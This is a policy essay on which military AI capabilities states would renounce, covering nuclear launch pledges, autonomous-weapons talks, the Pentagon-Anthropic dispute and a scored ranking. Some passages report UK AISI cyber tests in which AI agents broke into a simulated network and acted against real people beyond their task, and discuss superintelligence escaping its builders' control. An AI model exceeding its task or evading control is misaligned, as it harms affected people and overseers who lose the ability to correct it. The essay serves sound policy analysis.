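The Soviet Union came closest to automating nuclear launch. Its Perimeter system, which went into service in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. In a crisis, officers would switch it on. It would use light, radiation and seismic sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

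David Hoffman, an American journalist, reports in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009) that the Soviet leadership considered a version without the officers and rejected it. This is the best evidence that states give up little by promising human control, because Soviet leaders did not want a machine to launch the missiles even though they feared a sudden strike on Moscow more than almost anything.

Perimeter also shows how little human control may amount to. The officers in the bunker would be cut off and short of time, and would have only sensor data to judge what had happened. A government could still claim that people had made the decision. The system was designed decades ago around fixed rules, so a promise that mentions only AI might not cover it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

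Russia has not matched the Western promises. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked Moscow and Beijing to do so, but only Beijing did, and only in part. Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised that November, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president but does not address AI. A Russian refusal might mean that Moscow values an option it won't discuss, or only that it sees no reason to give Washington a diplomatic success during a war.

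The Western nuclear powers have also refused some restraints. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which called for keeping such systems under human control. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Three of the four had already promised much the same thing in their own words. They generally resist texts in which states without nuclear weapons tell them how to run theirs. But this resolution also covered the whole command system, where the armed forces do want AI, for example to sort data from warning satellites. By the fourth test, they accept restraints on the launch order itself and little beyond it.

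The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers could have put the promise in writing together when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their four-point statement, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on nuclear risks, but they did not mention AI. Putin said afterwards that the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

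### An unwritten promise in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi also met separately in Shenzhen. On 20 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that neither side would launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

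The promise extends beyond the nuclear weapons covered at Lima, but its limits are loose. Neither government has said what makes an operation major, and a person who approves a plan counts as "involved" even if machines then choose every target. There is also no sign that either army wanted a computer to start a war. Bessent said that the promise had "nothing to do with competition", which is close to an admission that neither side had to change its military plans. He added that American companies had to keep their lead in AI.

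The promise of human control does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) A future American president or Chinese general would therefore have no agreed text to appeal to. The two militaries' plans give them a reason to prefer vagueness. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than their opponents. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for people, commanders under pressure may come to follow the machine's recommendations.

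### Ten years of talks in Geneva

The term *autonomous weapon* usually refers to a weapon that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular arms, including a ban on blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a new rule. When it produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, the governments that wanted a ban negotiated the Ottawa Convention separately.

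At the convention's review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting formal negotiations on a binding treaty and finishing them within a year, but the proposal failed. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s reporting, describes an all-night session that broke down shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relying on Reuters, names the United States and Israel as opponents alongside Russia. The accounts are compatible, since Russia may have held out longest.

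The conference settled for asking a group of government experts to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The mandate does not require any state to stop developing, buying or using any weapon, and the consensus rule lets Russia or the United States block the result in 2028 as well.

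In the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, the opponents look isolated. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later, 164 voted for a similar text, but the United States had changed sides and voted against it, along with Russia and Israel. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross cited that vote when it criticised the outcome in Geneva.

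These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. According to Khaama Press, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, about sixty fewer than voted for the resolution. Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one and keep buying drones. Most of the states in the majority also had no large programme for autonomous weapons, which put them in a similar position to the distant signatories of the mine ban.

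### Who accepts what

The Red Cross proposes to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict and those designed to attack people, and to restrict the rest. Russia maintains that the existing laws of war are sufficient. The United States has long said something similar, but it has also issued its own rules. A Pentagon directive, first published in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive allows fully autonomous weapons, although many people read it as a ban. Senior officials must review and approve these weapons first, except for some kinds that the directive exempts.

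In 2023 the US State Department offered other countries a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Nearly sixty governments had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Its commitments include testing AI systems, training the people who use them and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Armies want most of this anyway, since an uncontrollable weapon endangers the army using it. The declaration has no legal force and bans no weapon. The first version, of February 2023, included a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but the State Department removed it before other countries endorsed the text that November.

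China seems more willing to accept a ban, at least on paper. Its 2018 position paper called for banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. But its definition covered only weapons that meet all five of its criteria: they are lethal, run without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill without distinguishing between targets, and learn on their own in ways that exceed what people expect. Hardly any general would want such a weapon. A ban drafted this way would leave the useful autonomous weapons legal, much as the Seabed Treaty left submarines alone.

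### What Ukraine shows about their value

Militaries have used some autonomy in weapons for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, introduced around 1980 to protect ships, can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without waiting for an order. In Ukraine, radio jamming has created demand for autonomy. A pilot steers a small attack drone by video link, and jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, where the drone flies low and close to the enemy. With *terminal guidance*, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone on course even if the link fails.

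Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An army needs almost seven drones per hit on average at a 15 percent hit rate, and fewer than two at 75 percent. Such figures come mainly from the people who build and fly the drones, who have reason to be optimistic. But even half the gain would be large for a country that buys drones by the million.

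In this method a person still chooses the target, so a ban on weapons that choose for themselves would not cover it. But software that can hold a target can also be made to search for one in a given area, which would let one pilot send out many drones at once. These drones are harder to classify, because whether a drone searches or only follows depends on its code, and an inspector who opened the casing would see the same camera and chip either way. Separability, meaning how easily a banned military use can be told apart from permitted ones, is therefore low here.

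Fibre-optic drones are an imperfect substitute for autonomy. Since 2024 both armies have flown drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which nobody can jam, so the pilot keeps full control to the end. But the spool adds weight, and the fibre limits the range and can snag. Each drone also still needs its own pilot, so an army does not get the main thing it would like from autonomy, which is more attacks with fewer people.

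American buying plans also show an interest in autonomous weapons. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced that it would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly with China in mind. It reportedly received only hundreds by the deadline, but it then asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy in its 2026 budget. The United States therefore scores high on the first test, whether a state has a programme for the weapon. Its spending plans are almost enough to explain its refusal to accept a ban in Geneva.

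### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government also refused a much smaller restraint. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate with no human involvement. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two exceptions. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but argued that present AI was too unreliable to run them. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use but would not let a supplier decide what the armed forces could do within the law. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the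 government had previously kept for firms with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

If the Pentagon was telling the truth, it rejected a limit on something it had no plans to do, as the Joint Chiefs did over the seabed in 1968. In the cost formula, that objection reflects p, the chance of wanting the weapon later. But Hegseth would probably have resisted any limit that a company wrote into a contract, because it would have let a private firm overrule commanders. The dispute is therefore better evidence about who may restrain the American armed forces than about how much they want these weapons.

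Anthropic's rival OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. OpenAI said its terms also kept people responsible for the use of force, but they relied on existing law and the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The Pentagon therefore gave up less than it would have under the terms Anthropic wanted. Neither set of terms would have made the United States renounce autonomous weapons, since it could have bought the software elsewhere.

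### Talking about frontier AI

The restraints discussed so far concern what armies do with AI. Limits on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems, would also affect how companies build it, and no government has accepted one by treaty. The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

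Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who also lead the two countries' trade talks, set up the dialogue in September. According to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, they held the first session during those talks. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, the governments announced the dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The two countries will use the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

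Neither version defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or requires an answer. So the two governments have to hold meetings, but neither has to stop anything. That is less than the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately of any accident that might set off one of its nuclear weapons, and to try to make the weapon harmless.

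A channel can still help if a government uses it, but China's record gives some reason to doubt that it would. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers and Beijing declined. Reporting an AI incident may also be more awkward than reporting a stray warhead. A government that warned its rival about an AI agent that had escaped its controls might reveal what the agent could do and how badly its makers had guarded it. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between openness and security, which may make governments more reluctant to use the channel than they were to announce it.

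Bessent wants the dialogue to do more. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against overestimating how far the two countries' interests agree. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), gave 27 November as the date of the next session.

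Trump had already ruled out most of what a stronger agreement might contain. Before Xi's visit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke instead of keeping AI under human control, echoing the language used in Lima. In Shenzhen Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. But he also said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, and Fox News reported him saying that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may favour rules that the United States writes for itself and oppose any written with other countries. His remarks are too vague to settle this, and the written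 record contains neither kind of limit.

The closest thing to a domestic limit is the accord that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. The accord requires the companies to supervise themselves more closely, but not to delay a model or refrain from training one, and the government accepted no limit on its own use of AI.

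The clearest restrictions of that autumn fell on China. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on exports of advanced AI chips, including for Chinese firms that rent computing power in data centres abroad. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in making such chips itself. China did not agree to these controls, which slow a rival's development without restricting America's. They serve what Maurer calls advantage, as the SALT freeze would have done if it had bound only Moscow.

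Some American politicians want stronger restraints, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. The administration has clear reasons for refusing. AI programmes are enormous, no other technology does the same job, and Trump has said he does not want new guardrails to endanger the American lead. If the two governments exchange testing methods, as Bessent hopes, the exchange will help each build safer models without limiting how many either builds.

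## Which AI capabilities states would give up

The weapons that states permanently gave up were ones they could do without, and several also endangered their owners. None of those bans had a serious economic cost, because bombs in orbit and missiles on the seabed had no commercial use. AI is different because the software that finds a tank in a photograph closely resembles software that hospitals and shops pay for.

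A rough way to extend the historical pattern is to score each AI capability from 0 to 3 on four questions, with a large military power such as the United States or China in mind:

- *Military value*: how much does it add to what the state can already do by other legal means?
- *Economic value*: how much does it earn or save outside the armed forces?
- *Danger to the owner*: how likely is it to harm the state that has it, by accident, by escaping control or by reaching its enemies?
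- *Separability*: how easily could a ban single it out and remove it without harming permitted uses?

Military and economic value make a state more reluctant to give something up, while danger and separability make it less so:

reluctance = 2 × military value + economic value − danger to the owner − separability

Scores range from −6, for a capability a state would gladly give up, to 9. Military value counts double because it had the most influence on which bans lasted, and Scharre and Lamberth also rank it first. The scores are judgements that no government or institute has published, and a one-point gap between two capabilities means little. The weight on economic value is the least certain, because the old bans provide no test of it.

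### What makes a use separable

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) divides separability into two parts. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian ends. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions share the same development work, where states deploy them, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much inspectors can learn by accident. An inspector at a drone factory may learn a good deal about a country's whole army, while one at a nuclear fuel plant learns little about its tanks.

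Vaynman and Volpe's study covers 24 military technologies. Arms control was easiest for long-range missiles after 1970, which looked unlike space rockets and had few uses. Nuclear fuel plants look the same whether they serve power stations or bombs, but inspecting them reveals little else, so states accepted intrusive inspections. Warships have many uses but are easy to tell from civilian ships, so states could rely on their own intelligence to check compliance. Arms control is hardest for technologies that look the same in military and civilian use and are widespread, a category Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". They put cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology there. States reached only one agreement on those five, the Biological Weapons Convention, and compliance with it cannot be verified.

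A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change contributed more to the SALT agreements than better satellites did, though Vaynman's earlier work with Coe had stressed satellites. Civilian and military space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. In 1967 a satellite had few uses, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, and in the first round Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon.

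Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to land in the dead zone, because any sign of military purpose would lie deep in the code and because armies and companies will use the same systems. This forecast goes beyond their data, which leave out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and stealth. They describe AI as this kind of technology. They also treat AI as a single technology, but a state can promise that a person will give the order to launch nuclear weapons, and keep that promise, without anyone reading code. It therefore makes more sense to score each use of AI for separability.

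### Offensive cyber tools, score by score

The best recent evidence on any of these capabilities is about breaking into computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before and after release. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could finish with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models had exceeded that trend, and they solved the longest tasks so reliably that the test could barely measure their ability.

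AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder test from December, set in a simulated company network called Zero Energy, where the designers had planted no way to break in. The models started with access to the network but no passwords, and had to take over the research division's Windows machines. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the better model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

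The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, said that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

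The military value of such tools is probably 2. An attack that costs less than a day's wages for a skilled hacker is useful, but the great powers already employ many skilled hackers, so AI mostly lets them attack faster and in greater numbers. The tools' economic value is 1, because companies pay people to attack their networks and find weak points.

Danger to the owner also scores 2. AISI acknowledged in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 2026) that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people in ways their task did not call for. It paused its riskiest tests while it tightened controls. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The tools also spread quickly, so a state that builds one may soon face others who have it. AISI found in July that the best downloadable model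 trailed the best closed models at cyber tasks by four to seven months.

Separability is 0 because finding a security hole to exploit it takes the same skill as finding it to fix it. The total is 2 × 2 + 1 − 2 − 0 = 3.

### The ranking

The table applies the same method to eight capabilities, from the one states would give up most easily to the one they would defend hardest.

| Capability | Military value | Economic value | Danger to owner | Separability | Reluctance |
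|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons without a human decision | 0: submarines already ensure retaliation | 0: no market | 3: a false alarm could start a nuclear war | 2: a person can hold the key, but outsiders can't see the software | −5 |
| Public help for would-be makers of biological weapons | 0: great powers have their own scientists and nuclear weapons | 0: no lawful market | 3: disease or terrorists could reach the owner's own people | 1: the same biology serves medicine | −4 |
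| Anti-personnel autonomous weapons | 2: they resist jamming and need fewer pilots, but piloted drones remain | 0: no civilian market | 1: they may hit their own side | 1: only code separates them from guided drones | 2 |
| Offensive cyber tools | 2: tests of December 2026, but human hackers remain | 1: firms pay for attacks on their own networks | 2: agents exceeded their task in 2026 tests | 0: defenders need the same skills | 3 |
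| Mass surveillance | 2: rulers value control at home, but informers and wiretaps remain | 1: sales of cameras and software | 0: little risk to the state itself | 1: ordinary policing uses the same cameras | 4 |
| Intelligence and targeting support | 3: staff can't sort as much data by hand | 0: small sales beside civilian AI | 1: errors, though people can check | 0: logistics and mapping use the same software | 5 |
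| Automated AI research | 3: it would speed up every other capability | 2: companies get better products sooner | 2: British warning of November 2026 | 0: it looks like ordinary programming | 6 |
| Training of frontier models | 3: most of the other capabilities depend on it | 3: more than $400 billion of investment by four companies in 2025 | 1: most of the danger comes from later use | 0: one model serves the army and the economy | 8 |

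The investment figure is the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, much of which went on data centres for AI.

A little new evidence could change the order of the four capabilities in the middle of the table. If AI tools proved able to break into well-defended real networks, the military value of offensive cyber tools would rise to 3 and their total to 5. They would then be level with targeting support and harder to give up than mass surveillance. If defenders used the same models to close holes faster than attackers could find them, their military value and total might both fall to 1, which would make cyber tools easier to give up than autonomous weapons.

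The top and bottom of the ranking are much less sensitive to changes in the scores. Even with a military value of 3, automatic nuclear launch would score only 1, still below autonomous weapons. Training frontier models would score at least 6 even with the maximum danger score. Counting military value once instead of twice leaves the order almost unchanged, with surveillance and targeting support tied.

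Older weapons help show what the totals mean. Bombs in orbit score about −4 for the superpowers in 1967, and both kept that ban. Anti-personnel mines score about −2 for Finland when it joined the Ottawa Convention and 0 when it left, because their military value had risen by one point. Battleships score about 4 for Japan in 1922, and it abandoned that treaty fourteen years later. These cases shaped the scale, so the fact that they fit does not test it. But six of the eight AI capabilities score higher than mines did for Finland when it gave notice of withdrawal.

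### Where one row hides two promises

The biological row covers only help that a commercial model might give to strangers. Governments have little reason to want that. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025, which was otherwise about winning the AI race, asked federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Leading American companies have put extra safeguards on their strongest models since 2025. A government's promise not to use such models in its own secret laboratories would score differently. For the Soviet Union of 1972, the military value of such use would have been 2 or 3, and the total at least 0.

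Mass surveillance divides in a similar way. A democracy with working courts might score its value at 1 instead of 2, which lowers the total to 2. The European Union's AI Act has banned several uses since February 2025, including scraping photographs from the internet to build databases of faces. But the act exempts systems that states use only for national security, so it leaves out the users most likely to want them. A treaty on surveillance would also be hard to justify because a government gains little when a rival agrees not to watch its own citizens. China, for example, would gain almost nothing if the United States promised not to watch Americans.

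Targeting support scores high partly because no promise of human control has restricted it. A commander can accept a rule that a person must approve each strike and still want software that proposes a hundred strikes an hour. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of its contract for Maven, a system that helps find and select targets, to about $1.3 billion.

Spending and official strategies both suggest that states want to keep frontier training. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to have AI agents and devices in use across more than 90 percent of the relevant markets by 2030. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump credited AI with "extraordinary prosperity and growth" and rejected international rules for it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* (2026).

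### Red lines and what researchers fear

Campaigners and scientists have drawn up their own lists of things AI should never do. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. Its examples include giving AI command of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, help with weapons of mass destruction, AI that copies itself, and AI that nobody can shut down. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 named a similar set, including systems that improve themselves without explicit human approval.

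The first two items in the table appear on the 2025 list, but so do autonomous weapons and surveillance, which states would be much less willing to give up. The lists and the ranking differ most on automated AI research. The Beijing scientists put unapproved self-improvement among their most serious concerns, but it is next to last in the ranking. The lists are based on harm to humanity and the ranking on what governments would give up, so this difference shows where a red line would meet the most resistance.

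Some red lines are also narrower than their headings suggest. The 2025 call's red line on cyber attacks covers the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt vital infrastructure, so an intelligence agency that keeps its agents under control could carry on as before. Governments have long negotiated such exemptions for themselves, and this one would lower the reluctance score considerably.

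Experts' concern about an AI capability also differs from states' willingness to give it up. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers which outcomes deserved substantial or extreme concern. Dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their people, were each chosen by 73 percent, but the ranking puts the two eight points apart. The researchers were rating how bad the outcomes would be, and few of them know what defence ministries would accept, so a survey of officials would be a better check on the scores.

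Newer lists avoid the problem by naming no capability. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed in November 2026: AI that does what people want and that they can stop, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and AI that serves the public good. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" based on them in November 2027. A few days after Burnham's proposal, the Ditchley Foundation published ten principles from a meeting of technology companies that King Charles had convened. They say that humans must always be in control because the "stakes are ultimate", according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Almost any government or company could accept either text without changing its plans, at least until someone defines control.

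### An AI that nobody could control

The table scores today's models and their near successors. The hardest case is a system much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, which researchers call *superintelligence*. (The Trump administration uses the word for AI in general.) The builders of such a system might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

Some people regard superintelligence as an unwanted weapon in the strict sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that anyone who built it with present methods would lose control of it and die along with everyone else. Two months later their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a draft treaty under which the United States, China and other countries would cap the size of training runs and gather AI chips in monitored facilities.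 In October 2025 a statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the system's owner can't direct it, so the danger also eliminates its military and economic value to that owner. The scores become 0, 0, 3 and 0, for a total of −3, close to the score for help with biological weapons. A government that doubts the danger would score the same system 3, 3, 1 and 0, for a total of 8. No other capability's score changes so much because of a single belief.

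A simple sum shows how strong that belief has to be. Suppose a superintelligence that stays under control would be worth 10 to its builder, one that escapes would cost the builder 90, and the government puts the chance of escape at q. Building is then worth

(1 − q) × 10 − q × 90 = 10 − 100q

A government acting alone should hold back if it puts q above 10 percent. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least 10 percent. The values of 10 and 90 are invented, but with any such numbers the decision depends on estimates that well-informed people dispute.

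The decision is harder if a rival is going to build the machine anyway, using the same methods. Both countries would lose 90 in an escape whichever of them built it, so holding back would give up the 10 without reducing the risk. Bombs in orbit were different, because the United States was no worse off without them whatever the Soviet Union did. At a q of 20 percent, both governments would do better if neither built the machine, so a treaty could help both a great deal. But each must believe that q is high and trust that the other believes it too, so the more sceptical government decides whether there is a treaty.

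The sceptical case rests on how governments behave now. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The American AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain gives AISI, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected states to take the advantage from superintelligence so seriously that they would sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded. The threat of sabotage would restrain states, but each would try to escape it.

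There are some signs of movement the other way. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AISI believes, but isn't certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The day after his Shenzhen speech, Trump announced that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails", saying that superintelligence "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Nobody has said what the guardrails would contain. Slowing down would also be easier for Britain than for the United States and China, since it isn't competing for first place and would give up less.

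### The argument of 1969 again

Nixon's public argument against germ weapons, that nobody could control their effects, sounds much like the case against superintelligence. The similarity is only partly encouraging, because the United States had nuclear weapons as a substitute for germ weapons, and superintelligence has no existing substitute. Fear of uncontrollable effects also did not stop the Soviet Union, which wanted germ weapons.

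The danger also comes at a different time. A refrigerated germ bomb did little harm until someone used it, so a cautious government could keep a stock and decide later what to do with it. An AI that could escape its builders might do so during training or testing, before any leader had decided to use it. That makes it worse to own than a germ weapon and harder to keep as a hedge, because a state can't safely store the finished system.

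The quality of the evidence may matter most. The United States had at least tested its germ agents by 1969, but nobody can test a superintelligence in advance. Governments have only smaller incidents to go on, such as the test agents that exceeded their task at AISI, and a sceptic can fairly answer that the staff noticed and tightened the controls. A serious accident might change minds quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. Unless that happens, Washington and Beijing will probably keep scoring superintelligence much closer to 8 than to −3.

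### Which pledges need checks

A promise that people will make nuclear launch decisions needs almost no checking, because no government is known to want to let AI make them. It would also change little. Governments would give up about as little by jointly promising to keep public models from helping with biological weapons, but that promise would need more work within each country, because the people tempted to break it are companies rushing to release models and individuals with bad intentions. It would also need many signatories, because if downloadable models catch up with the best closed ones within months in biology, as they do in hacking, one careless country could undo the efforts of the rest.

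For autonomous weapons and cyber tools, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own. A rule against attacking hospitals' computers, for example, could be checked without reading anyone's code, because the effects would be visible. They admit that other states could respond only after the damage was done. After a cyber attack, those states would also have to establish who was responsible, and a government can usually deny involvement. Penalties would have to be large enough to make up for the chance of never being caught.

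Limits on training frontier models would need the strongest checks. The largest training runs use enormous numbers of chips and enormous amounts of electricity, so satellites and utility records could help find the data centres, much as satellites once found missile silos, but they couldn't show what was running inside. A treaty might therefore cap total computing power whatever its purpose, as SALT I counted launchers without looking at the warheads. Nobody would have to tell military from civilian work, but the economic cost would be high because the cap would restrict both. Inspectors inside the buildings could enforce a finer rule, but they might expose the secrets that companies and armies most want to protect.

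The speed of AI progress adds to the difficulty. If the trend that AISI measured in cyber tasks continued, a state that cheated unnoticed for a year would have models that could handle tasks nearly six times as long as before. A penalty that took a year to arrange, like most trade sanctions, might come too late to matter. The parties would need to agree in advance on a penalty that takes effect immediately, such as cutting off chip supplies.

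Automated AI research would be harder still to police, because it can run on a company's existing computers and looks like ordinary programming. A more realistic first step is to require companies to report how much of the work AI systems are doing and let outside experts check. These requirements are close to two of Burnham's guardrails. Governments could probably accept them, because companies would give up some secrecy without having to slow down. The reports and checks would mainly give Washington and Beijing better evidence about q.
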